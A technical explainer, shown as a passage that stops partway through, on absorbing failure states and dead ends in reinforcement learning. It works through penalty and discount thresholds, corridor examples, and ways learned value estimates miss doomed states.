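# Absorbing failure states in reinforcement learning and why step-wise value estimates can miss them

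## What an absorbing failure state is

In reinforcement learning, an absorbing failure state is a situation that an agent cannot escape and that means failure, either immediately or some steps later. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Many failures coincide with a bad reward, as when a robot falls and its score drops. In other tasks, the decisive mistake comes well before the bad reward, and the rewards in between look normal or even better than normal. Anyone judging the agent step by step during that stretch will find nothing wrong, although no later action can prevent the failure.

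### States, rewards and values

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It then receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which the environment determines. This probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. Real sensor readings often leave out some of this information. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

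The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run. The quantity to maximise is the return,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

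The value of a state, $v_\pi(s)$, is the return to expect from that state if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action value, $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Both depend on the policy, and the same state can be excellent for a careful agent and hopeless for a reckless one. The optimal value, $v_*(s)$, is the highest value that any policy can achieve there. Values at neighbouring steps obey the Bellman equation,

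$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\right],$$

which equates the value of a state with the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. Through this equation a distant event affects the value of every state that leads to it.

Solving the equation exactly takes full knowledge of the probabilities and, in most tasks of interest, far too much computation; backgammon alone has about $10^{20}$ positions. Agents therefore learn an estimate of the value, called a critic, which is usually a neural network. One way to train it is to wait until a run is over and move the estimate for each visited state towards the return that actually followed. The alternative is bootstrapping, which updates the estimate after every step from the estimate for the next state:

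$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\right],$$

with a small step size $\alpha$. Bootstrapping does not have to wait for the end of a run, and in practice it often learns faster. The price is that each update is only as good as the estimate it borrows. After a first crash, one-step bootstrapping corrects the estimate for the last state before the crash, and earlier states catch up only as the agent passes through them again.

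### Failure states, dead ends and traps

Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from 1981, illustrates the problem. A warehouse keeper has to push boxes onto an equal number of marked target squares, but can push only one box at a time and can never pull. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with four boxes on an eight-by-eight grid. Nothing in this version happens by chance and the agent observes the whole board, so neither bad luck nor missing information can explain a lost level.

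Suppose the keeper pushes a box into a corner that is not a target. The keeper would have to stand inside a wall to push it out, so the level is lost at that point, but the game continues. The keeper can still deliver the other three boxes, and if the designer rewards each delivery, the keeper can collect three more rewards after the loss. A box against a long, straight wall is a less obvious case. The keeper can push it left and right along the wall but never away from it, so the level is also lost if no target lies along that wall.

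A failure state is one that counts as the failure itself, such as a crash, a death, or an unsolved board at the deadline. The lost level becomes a failure state only when the episode runs out of time with the puzzle unsolved. A failure state is absorbing by mathematical convention, because the run stops there and no further reward arrives. The end of a successful run is absorbing in the same way.

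The board with the cornered box is a dead end, a state that has not failed yet but from which every possible course of action ends in failure. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state $s$ with $P^*(s) = 0$, where $P^*(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching the goal from $s$ that any policy can achieve. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses the bad outcome instead, so a patient is in a dead end if death is certain whatever treatment follows. Only the first definition covers a robot locked in a harmless room, which will never reach its goal but will never have a bad outcome either. The two definitions agree if a run that never succeeds counts as a failure, as it automatically does when there is a deadline.

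Whether a failure is absorbing depends as much on the actions available to the agent as on the agent's position. Many versions of Sokoban have an undo key, and an agent that can use it can recover after pushing a box into a corner.

An agent in a dead end can never return to a state from which success is possible. If some action had even a small chance of leading to such a state, success would have been possible from the dead end too, which contradicts the definition. Dead ends and failure states together therefore form a closed set, and the agent enters this absorbing region at the first dead end, perhaps long before the failure state. Fatemi and colleagues also define a rescue state, from which a good outcome is reachable with certainty, but they stress that the agent must still find the right action at every later step, so one wrong choice can end the rescue. In Life-Gate, their toy grid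 problem, an agent in the dead-end region still chooses moves but wanders for a random number of steps before it arrives at a "death gate". *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), describes how ordinary exploration during training can need a prohibitive number of steps where dead ends are numerous and the positive rewards are far away.

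Failure can also be certain for one agent and avoidable for another. For example, a Sokoban agent might step back and forth between two squares of a solvable board until time runs out. Those two squares form a policy-specific trap, a set of states that this agent never leaves although another policy could. In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, Otsubo (2024) calls a state a dead end for the policy $\pi$ if $\pi$ has no chance of reaching the goal from it, and simply a dead end if no policy has any chance. Otsubo also defines an "attention state", from which at least one policy has no chance. Every dead end is a dead end for $\pi$, and every dead end for $\pi$ is an attention state, but neither statement holds in reverse. The attention label is a weak warning in most tasks, because nearly every state has some policy that never reaches the goal from it.

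These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Switching to a better policy can still rescue the agent from a trap, but a dead end requires intervening before the agent enters it. An alarm that detects the failure state itself can be perfectly accurate and still go off too late to help. Traps and dead ends are the easier pair to confuse, because the obvious test does not separate them. If an agent is restarted a thousand times from one state and fails every time, that is strong evidence that this agent will fail from there, but weak evidence that every other policy would too.

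*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) gives a formal example of this mistake. The method assigns each state a cost value, the discounted cost of future failure, and treats states above a threshold as dead ends. When this value is computed for the best possible recovery policy, every safe state has a cost of exactly zero, and a suitable threshold separates safe states from dead ends. But when it is computed for the agent's current task policy, a safe state can have a high cost merely because that policy tends to lead into danger from there. The method then mislabels the safe state as a dead end, and the agent avoids places it has hardly explored.

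### The viability kernel

Control engineers approach the same boundary from the safe side. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, start from a failure set $\mathcal{X}_F$ that the system should never enter. The viability kernel is the set of states from which failure can be avoided for ever:

$$\mathcal{X}_V = \{x : \text{there is a controller } u \text{ with } \phi^u_x(t) \notin \mathcal{X}_F \text{ for all } t\},$$

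where $\phi^u_x(t)$ is the position at time $t$ of a system that starts in $x$ under the controller $u$. Outside the kernel lie the failure set and the dead ends. A system that leaves the kernel fails within finite time, whatever the controller does next.

A car on a straight track shows why a rule such as "never take a step into the failure set" is too weak. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres ahead, the car is already outside the kernel and will hit the wall in two seconds even under full braking. At half that speed, it could stop from the same spot with 20 metres to spare. A controller that checks only for contact with the wall would treat both cases as safe.

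Massiani and colleagues work with deterministic systems, in which every state is either viable or doomed. Stochastic systems can also have states from which even the best policy sometimes fails. Kolobov and colleagues therefore distinguish between dead ends that a good policy can avoid entirely, given a known starting state, and dead ends that no policy can be certain to avoid. Their example of the second kind is climbing Mount Everest, where every plan carries some risk of death. In such tasks, a dead end in a recorded run does not prove that the agent made a mistake, and a policy is judged more fairly by comparing its probability of failure with the lowest achievable one.

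### A robot, a patrol and a corridor

A small example shows the different ways a failure can go unnoticed. A robot guards a building. At each step it can choose "patrol", which gives a reward of 1, leaves it where it is, and can be repeated forever, or "shortcut", which leads into a corridor of $n$ states. Moving into each corridor state gives a reward of 2. Once in the corridor, the robot cannot turn back, and the move out of the last state is the failure, with a penalty of $p$.

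Every corridor state is a dead end, and every move into one gives twice the reward of a safe move. The rewards might be 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and then $-p$. On a chart of reward per step, the step that makes failure unavoidable looks like an improvement.

Now suppose the robot's policy is almost right: at each patrol step it takes the shortcut with probability 0.01. Once the policy is settled there are no choices left to model, and the decision process turns into an absorbing Markov chain. This is a random process in which every state can eventually reach some absorbing state. The remaining states are transient, meaning that the process passes through them and in the end does not return. With the transient states listed first, the table of transition probabilities has the form

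$$P = \begin{pmatrix} Q & R \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}.$$

The block $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving between transient states, and the exit block $R$ those of moving from a transient state into an absorbing one. The zeros and the identity matrix $I$ express the fact that nothing leaves an absorbing state. The $k$-th power of $Q$ gives the probability of being in each transient state after $k$ steps, so adding up all the powers gives the expected number of visits:

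$$N = I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I - Q)^{-1}.$$

Each row of $N$ sums to the expected number of steps before absorption, and the product $NR$ contains the probability of ending in each absorbing state. For a corridor of two states, with the transient states in the order patrol, first corridor state, second corridor state,

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad N = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad NR = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

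The robot is certain to fail eventually. On average, it enters the corridor after 100 steps and fails after 102. The chance that it is still patrolling after 500 steps is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. The robot looks much better in short tests. In about 60% of 50-step trials, it never takes the shortcut, and most of the rest will show a higher average reward up to the moment of failure.

The column $NR$ has the entry 1 for both the patrol state and the corridor. In the corridor, this value holds for every policy because the robot has no choices left. On patrol, it depends on the policy, since a robot that never takes the shortcut stays safe forever from the same state. A Markov chain describes one policy at a time, so its absorption probabilities don't distinguish a dead end from a state that this agent mishandles. Finding the dead ends requires a calculation over all policies, such as the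 $P^*(s)$ of Kolobov and colleagues. A state can be transient in the chain and still be a dead end, as the corridor states are.

When a run can also end successfully, $NR$ gives the probability of each outcome. If each patrol step also has a 4% chance that the shift ends and the robot docks safely, the robot makes 20 patrol steps on average, docks in 80% of runs and fails in the other 20%.

### Where the failure can go unnoticed

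None of this is invisible to an exact value function. By the Bellman equation the last corridor state is worth $-p$, the one before it $2 - \gamma p$, and so on back to the entrance, so the penalty reaches the decision at which the robot could still have stayed on patrol. When an agent or its overseer misses the failure all the same, at least one of the following has gone wrong:

- The objective. With a small penalty, or a discount factor that makes the end of the corridor count for little, the shortcut really does have the higher value, and a perfect critic will recommend it.
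- The learned estimate. The objective may be sound while the critic is wrong, for instance because training contained few runs to the end of the corridor or because bootstrapping has not yet carried the penalty back to the entrance.
- The state summary, the information on which the agent or its critic bases a judgment. If the corridor and the patrol route give the same sensor readings, a single estimate has to serve for both.
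- The view ahead. A planner that simulates 10 steps of a 20-state corridor and stops there counts 20 points for the shortcut against 10 for the patrol.

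## Checking whether the reward, the penalty and the discount can show the failure

If the objective makes the corridor worth more than the patrol, more training will not help, because an agent with a perfect critic would still take the corridor. In simple cases, a designer can find this mistake with arithmetic before training starts.

### When a finite penalty is enough

The usual way to discourage failure is to subtract a penalty $p$ from the reward when the system fails. Massiani and colleagues studied when this works. They call a value function safe if every policy that is optimal for it avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel and earns as much as any failure-free policy can. For deterministic systems, they prove that there is always a finite penalty that produces a safe value function, provided that a system that can no longer avoid failure fails within at most $T_f$ steps,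 for some fixed $T_f$.

The limit on how long a doomed run can last matters because discounting multiplies a penalty that is $T$ steps away by $\gamma^T$. An agent that could delay failure for arbitrarily long could shrink any fixed penalty to almost nothing. A deterministic system with finitely many states always has such a limit. A doomed run longer than the number of doomed states would visit one of them twice, and the agent could then repeat that loop forever and never fail, which contradicts the state being doomed.

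The proof compares the best way of leaving the kernel with the worst way of staying in it. A doomed state is worth at most

$$R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} - p\,\gamma^{T_f},$$

which is the highest possible reward at every step up to the failure, minus the penalty at the latest possible moment. If even the best exit is worth less than the worst stay, no optimal policy leaves. Solving that condition for $p$ gives the threshold

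$$p^* = \left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}.$$

- $R_U$ is the highest reward for any step that starts outside the kernel, so the first term is the most that a doomed agent can collect.
- $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for a step that does not end in the kernel, and $R_{\text{in}}$ the lowest reward for a step that does. Their difference is the immediate temptation to leave.
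- $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best failure-free policy. It measures what the agent gives up by leaving.
- The factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$ makes up for the discounting of the penalty, and it grows exponentially with the time to failure.

In theory, any penalty above the threshold is harmless, however large. A policy that never fails never incurs it, so raising the penalty lowers only the values outside the kernel. The threshold is also conservative, because it compares the highest return from leaving the kernel at any state with the lowest return from staying in it at any state, and those two states may be far apart.

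The shape of the reward can matter as much as the discount. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When only the target equilibrium earned a reward of 1, a failure penalty of 1 was enough. When they rewarded every position near the target regardless of speed, the satellite could collect rewards on its way to a crash, and the penalty had to rise to 111. When they instead subtracted reward for high speed and for thrust, the penalty had to be at least 136, because some safe states now gave low rewards.

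### The penalty for the corridor

In the corridor example, patrolling for ever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. The shortcut gives $n$ rewards of 2 and then the penalty, so it is worth

$$2\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^n p.$$

The patrol is better if

$$p > \frac{1-2\gamma^n}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^n} = \frac{\gamma^{-n}-2}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, $\gamma^n$ is 0.349. The penalty must exceed $(2.868 - 2)/0.1$, or about 8.7. The other cases follow in the same way:

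| Discount factor | Corridor length | $\gamma^n$ | Patrol | Shortcut without penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.349 | 10 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.122 | 10 | 17.6 | 62 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.00515 | 10 | 19.9 | 1,920 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.605 | 100 | 79.0 | no penalty needed |

At a discount of 0.9, the shortcut's advantage hardly changes as the length increases from 20 to 50 steps, but the required penalty grows thirtyfold. At a discount of 0.99, losing the patrol's future rewards is enough to deter the agent without a penalty until the length reaches 69 steps.

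The general threshold comes out 2 higher for the corridor, for example 10.7 instead of 8.7 at $n = 10$ (with $T_f = n-1$, counted from the first corridor state), because it allows for a reward of 2 on the failing step as well. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simpler bound that needs only the range of the rewards, the discount and the time to failure $H$. They charge a cost $C$ at every step for ever after the failure and show that unsafe actions are always worse if

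$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

A penalty of $C$ per step forever equals a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $r_{\max} = 2$, $r_{\min} = 1$ and $H = n$ reproduces the numbers in the table exactly.

The last row of the table depends on the patrol having a positive reward. If the designer subtracts 1.5 from every reward, a patrol step earns -0.5 and a corridor step earns 0.5. The difference between them is still 1, but failure now also ends the patrol's negative rewards. The required penalty becomes $(\gamma^{-n} - 0.5)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 115 for the case that previously needed no penalty. Raising the discount can now increase the required penalty. For $n = 10$, the penalty must exceed 24 at a discount of 0.9, but 61 at 0.99, because a higher discount gives more weight to the patrol's future negative rewards. Massiani and colleagues found the same effect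 in a continuous-time example of a robot on a shelf.

### How much a discount leaves of the future

Discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to ending the run with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, so that it lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) interpret the discount this way in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, where they train a safety filter, a program that replaces dangerous actions. An agent with a discount of 0.9 plans as if the run will last ten steps on average and has about a 0.5% chance of lasting more than 50.

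Their filter earns 1 for every safe step and $-1/(1-\gamma)$ at a failure, which ends the run. If the failure comes after exactly $T$ safe steps, the value is $(1-2\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, so a designer can calculate the time to failure from the value. At a discount of 0.99, a value of zero corresponds to failure after 69 steps. If the time to failure is random, the same calculation gives a lower bound on its average. The size of the penalty matters much less when no task reward competes with the failure signal. Massiani and colleagues note that if the task reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty gives a safe value function.

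The discount also affects how long an evaluation has to run. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much an agent loses when random actions replace its own for a few steps, and they cut each simulation off after $h$ steps. They define the horizon error as the share of the discounted loss that lies beyond the cut. If the losses follow the same distribution at every step, its expected size is $\gamma^h$. An error of at most $\epsilon$ then requires

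$$h = \lceil \log_\gamma \epsilon \rceil,$$

which for 1% is 44 steps at a discount of 0.9 and 459 steps at 0.99.

Absorbing failures break the assumption behind this formula, because their rewards look normal for a long time and then drop sharply. In the 50-state corridor with a discount of 0.9, a penalty of 2,000 is enough to make the patrol better than the shortcut. But a 44-step evaluation, supposedly accurate to 1%, scores the shortcut at 19.8 and the patrol at 9.9, because it stops six steps before the penalty. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest a horizon long enough to make later rewards negligible. However, a penalty large enough to overcome discounting is not negligible, so the evaluation has to cover the time to failure, whatever horizon the formula gives.

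### Why not use an enormous penalty

Larger penalties do no harm in theory, but the theory assumes exact values. A neural network shares its parameters between safe and doomed states, so a very low value on one side of the boundary can distort the estimates on the other. Massiani and colleagues say their analysis does not hold in this case and leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough. They also warn of poor exploration and badly conditioned learning problems, in which a few huge numbers obscure the small differences that matter for the task. With a penalty of 1,920, an error of 1% of the penalty is about 19, nearly twice the value of the patrol.

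*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) measured the trade-off on a small grid with a lava square. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and random moves replaced a quarter of its own. Across lava penalties between 0 and 5, small penalties produced unsafe policies, while the agent took longer to learn with large ones. The grid was small enough for a table of values, so the slowdown can occur without a neural network.

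A better remedy for a long corridor is to apply the penalty earlier. If the robot receives it on entering the corridor, the discount no longer shrinks it, and a penalty of 9.9 is enough in the case that needed 1,920. This requires knowing that the entrance is a dead end, but even partial evidence helps. When one doomed state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the first.

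Some algorithms reward randomness in the policy, which is called entropy regularisation. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty can then rule out failure completely, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. A large enough penalty still makes the most likely action safe, but the penalty needed grows with the weight on randomness. In deployment, taking the most likely action is safer than sampling, because even a 0.01% chance of a fatal action per step adds up to a 63% chance of failure over 10,000 steps.

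### When some risk is allowed or unavoidable

Penalties are a poor tool for allowing a little risk. Massiani and colleagues show this with one safe state and one failure state. One action keeps the system safe and earns nothing. The other earns a reward but leads to failure, and the agent chooses it with probability $\theta$. With a discount of 0.1, and counting the decision once as the paper's formulas do, the expected reward and the discounted risk are both $0.1\,\theta$. If the allowed risk is 0.01, the best choice is $\theta = 0.1$. The penalised objective, however, is

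$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p).$$

For $p$ below 10 the best choice is to fail every time, and for $p$ above 10 it is never to take the risk. At exactly 10 every $\theta$ scores zero, so the desired policy is optimal, but an algorithm could settle on any other. A designer who requires "at most 1% risk" has to state it as a separate constraint.

When outcomes are random, the agent also needs a larger penalty to prefer the safest policy. Without discounting, suppose a risky policy collects $G$ more reward than a safer one but has a failure probability that is $\Delta$ higher. The safer policy has the higher expected return only if the penalty $p$ exceeds $G/\Delta$, so small differences in risk require large penalties. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a general bound, setting the reward for an unsafe ending below $(R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,D/C$, where $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of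 a run and $C$, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. Both are hard to know in advance. Their practical algorithm uses the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far, so the penalty depends on a critic that may be wrong.

### Objectives for tasks with dead ends

Kolobov and colleagues proposed three objectives for tasks with a goal, all of which use undiscounted costs instead of rewards. The right one depends on whether the agent can avoid dead ends with certainty and whether failure carries a finite penalty.

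If the start state is known and at least one policy is certain to reach the goal, the agent can minimise the expected cost. A run that enters a dead end accumulates cost for ever, so every policy that might miss the goal has an infinite expected cost. A solvable Sokoban board with a cost per move and no deadline meets these conditions. Adding a discount would weaken the penalty for dead ends by making their total cost finite. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cost of 1 per move adds up to 10 if the agent never solves the board and 9.9 if it solves it in 44 moves, so the two outcomes score almost the same.

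In some tasks, no policy can be certain of avoiding a dead end, but the loss from reaching one is finite. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone with an expensive ticket for a concert in another city, who can take a costly private jet or a cheap flight with a risky connection. Missing the concert loses only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight may be the sensible choice. A finite penalty $D$ suits such cases, but charging it only at dead ends can make a state that might reach the goal count as worse than a dead end. Suppose a state's only action costs $\epsilon(D+1)$ and leads to the goal with probability $\epsilon$ and to a dead end otherwise. The state's expected cost is $D + \epsilon$, while a dead end's is $D$. Kolobov and colleagues fix this by letting the agent give up in any state for a penalty of $D$, which caps every state's expected cost at $D$.

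For the ascent of Everest, they treat the cost of failure as infinite. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so costs can't be used to compare policies. They instead choose the policy most likely to reach the goal, and break ties by the expected cost of successful runs. *The Weakest Link* (2026) describes the same difficulty in language-model training: if no policy can satisfy a constraint, an unboundedly large penalty gives every policy a score of minus infinity. The paper's check is to set the limit from correct answers that an existing model has already produced, so that at least some runs are known to satisfy it.

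Kolobov and colleagues prove that a finite penalty $D$ above some threshold gives the same optimal policies as an infinite one. Below that threshold, the policy with the lowest expected cost can have a much lower chance of reaching the goal than necessary. In their example, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time. With $D = 4$ both have an expected cost of 3, and with any smaller penalty the risky action has the lower expected cost. They know of no principled way to choose $D$ in advance. In tests on 21 planning problems, $D = 500$ gave the right policy every time, and solving the finite version was at least ten times faster than solving the infinite one.

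Another option is to reward only a safe arrival at the goal. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in deterministic tasks, the discounted value is $\gamma^N$ when the agent arrives after $N$ steps and zero when it never does. Every dead end then has a value of zero without any penalty, and discounting only favours faster arrival. In stochastic tasks, however, discounting can favour a faster route that is less likely to reach the goal. At a discount of 0.99, a route that always arrives after 100 steps has a value of 0.37, but one that arrives after 10 steps half the time has a value of 0.45. If safety matters more than speed, the probability of arrival has to take priority over discounted value with this reward too.

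### Choosing the discount and the penalty

The following procedure suits tasks in which a failure-free policy exists and chance plays a small part.

1. Estimate $H$, the longest time from a fatal decision to the penalty, in steps of the agent. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second every second from a top speed of 20 metres per second can put off a collision for almost four seconds, which is 40 steps at ten decisions per second and 400 at a hundred. A discount of 0.99 leaves 67% of the penalty in one case and 2% in the other. Recorded failures may give too low an estimate, since a trained agent can learn to delay.
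2. Choose a discount that leaves about half of the penalty, $\gamma^H \approx 0.5$, or roughly $\gamma = 1 - 0.7/H$. For $H = 50$ this is 0.986. Going much closer to 1 gives the critic longer sums to estimate, and can raise the required penalty where safe steps have negative rewards.
3. Compute the penalty from the bound of Thomas and colleagues, converted to a single payment:

$$p > \frac{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\gamma^{-H} - r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

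   With rewards between $-1$ and 1 and $H = 50$, this is about 218 at a discount of 0.986 and about 3,870 at 0.9.

4. Add a margin for errors in $H$. If the true time is 20 steps longer, the required penalty in this example grows by about 43% at 0.986 but eightfold at 0.9.
5. If the result is still hundreds of times larger than the total reward at stake, charge the penalty at an earlier sign of failure, or estimate the chance of failure separately.
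6. Work out the values of one known doomed route and one safe route by hand, right up to the failure, and check that the safe one wins. If the routes differ only in their chance of failure, multiply the discounted penalty by that difference first.

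## Checking whether the learned value estimate has picked the failure up

With a large enough penalty and a suitable discount, the exact value of every corridor state is low. But the agent acts on its critic's estimates, and a trained critic can still assign a doomed state as high a value as a safe one. Several faults can cause this, and they need different repairs.

### How long the penalty takes to reach the entrance

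Suppose a corridor has 20 states, the discount is 0.9, and the penalty is 100, well above the 62 that the objective requires. Suppose also that the critic is a table with one entry per state, all starting at zero, and that each bootstrapped update overwrites the old entry (a step size of 1). Each trip through the corridor then moves the penalty back by one state, so it reaches the entrance on the 20th trip and changes the estimate for taking the shortcut on the 21st.

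Until the penalty reaches the entrance, the critic's estimate of the entrance's value moves in the wrong direction. Each trip carries one more reward of 2 back to the entrance, so the estimate climbs from 2 after the first crash to 17.3 after the 19th. On the 20th, the penalty arrives and the estimate drops to 3.8. Shortly before that drop, the estimate seems to be leveling off, but at a value that is far too high.

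A smaller step size makes the delay much worse. At 0.1, half of the penalty's effect takes about 200 trips to reach the entrance. Updating each state from the run's full return avoids the problem. One crash is then enough at a step size of 1, and seven crashes produce half of the effect at 0.1. However, full returns vary more from run to run when outcomes are random.

Many algorithms use a second factor, $\lambda$, to shrink the influence of later steps on an update. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic learns from full returns, and at $\lambda = 0$ from the next state alone. With the common setting of 0.95, the final outcome keeps a little over a third of its weight in an update 20 steps earlier, but less than one part in 10,000 in an update 200 steps earlier. For a failure that far away, the critic again depends almost entirely on its own estimates.

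### Too few dead ends in the training data

Spanner is a standard planning problem in which a worker walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners along the way and tightens nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once, so a worker who walks past too many of them is in a dead end. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner trained neural networks on small Spanner problems, with at most 4 nuts and 6 spanners, and tested them on problems with up to 12 nuts and 24 spanners. They used actor-critic methods, in which a policy, the actor, learns from a critic that is itself still learning.

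The standard method solved 18 of the 22 test problems, and a variant that averages over all possible next states solved 15. The small validation problems gave no sign of these failures, as the learned policies needed 130.8 steps on average, compared with 130.7 for the best possible policy.

The researchers then replaced the neural critic with an exact calculation. They stored the policy's transition probabilities for every state and solved the Bellman equation directly. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and the discount is 0.999, so every dead end has a total discounted penalty of exactly $1/(1-\gamma) = 1{,}000$. The policy trained on these values solved all 22 problems. Ståhlberg and colleagues conclude that the actor-critic methods had not sampled dead ends often enough. They rule out a limit in what the network can represent, since their type of network can represent the features that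 identify a dead end in Spanner.

The result shows that the learned values were at fault, but it does not establish that sampling was the reason, because an exact solution also removes bootstrapping, which is very slow here. A dead end in Spanner has no final penalty to pass back, only a cost of 1 per step that has to accumulate. Starting from zero, the estimate takes 693 rounds of updates to get halfway to 1,000. Dead ends may not have been rare either. An average of 130 steps in such short corridors suggests that they made up roughly a tenth of the validation states. The exact method is not a general remedy, because it has to list every state, which was practical in only one of the other nine planning domains.

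### Dangers that the network forgets

A critic's value estimates for dangerous states can also become wrong after being accurate. As the agent improves, it stops crashing, and crashes disappear from the recent experience used for training. A table would keep its old entries, but each update to a neural network changes parameters shared across states, so its estimates for states no longer in the training data can drift.

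Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, named the resulting cycle after Sisyphus because the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, forgets it and has to experience it again. They studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action. In their toy problem, Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more reward for standing higher but falls off if it goes too far. A DQN quickly learned to stay near the top, but with further training it began always moving uphill and fell off the edge. A larger penalty does not prevent this, because the penalty disappears from the training data when the crashes do.

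Their remedy was a separate "fear model", a classifier that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next $k$ steps. It trains on equal shares of danger states, from the last $k$ steps before a catastrophe, and safe states, and it never discards the danger states. The DQN then learns from the target

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $F(s')$ is the fear model's output for the next state and $\lambda$ is here the weight of the fear penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone at most a share $\epsilon$ of the time, a perfect fear model costs at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in average reward.

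With $k = 5$, all the agents in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the same setting worked in some runs and failed in others. In the failed runs, the fear model responded only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues raised $k$ to 20. On the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model increased the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same. Replaying catastrophes more often did not improve on the plain DQN.

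Choosing $k$ is difficult because the label depends on the time before a crash, not on whether the agent could still have avoided it. In a 20-state corridor, $k = 5$ marks only states from which the robot can no longer avoid the crash. With $k = 30$, the labels include the decision that led to the crash, but also the last ten patrol steps, when the robot was safe.

### Estimates that are too high

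DQNs and similar methods bootstrap from the next action with the highest estimate, and that estimate is often too high. If five actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 1.16 on average.

Dead ends are especially prone to this bias because their actions tend to have equally low values. In a safe state with one clearly superior action, the maximum usually picks that action and the errors largely cancel out. The bias therefore narrows the gap between the estimated values of dead ends and safe states. It also accumulates over steps, and in a long dead end with a discount of 0.9, it can grow to ten times its single-step size. TD3, a control algorithm from 2018, counters the bias by training two critics and using the lower of their estimates.

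### Checking a critic against repeated continuations

Language models allow an unusually direct check of the learned value estimate. The state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. In the usual training on mathematics, the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discount. The value of a state, called the prefix value, is then the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there. Every local reward before the end is zero, whether the solution is on track or can no longer reach the right answer.

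To estimate this probability, a researcher has the model continue the same partial solution $K$ times and calculates the fraction of continuations that succeed. If the true probability is $\theta$, the standard error is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/K}$. This is at most 0.11 for 20 continuations and 0.03 for 256, and it approaches zero for states from which nearly every continuation fails.

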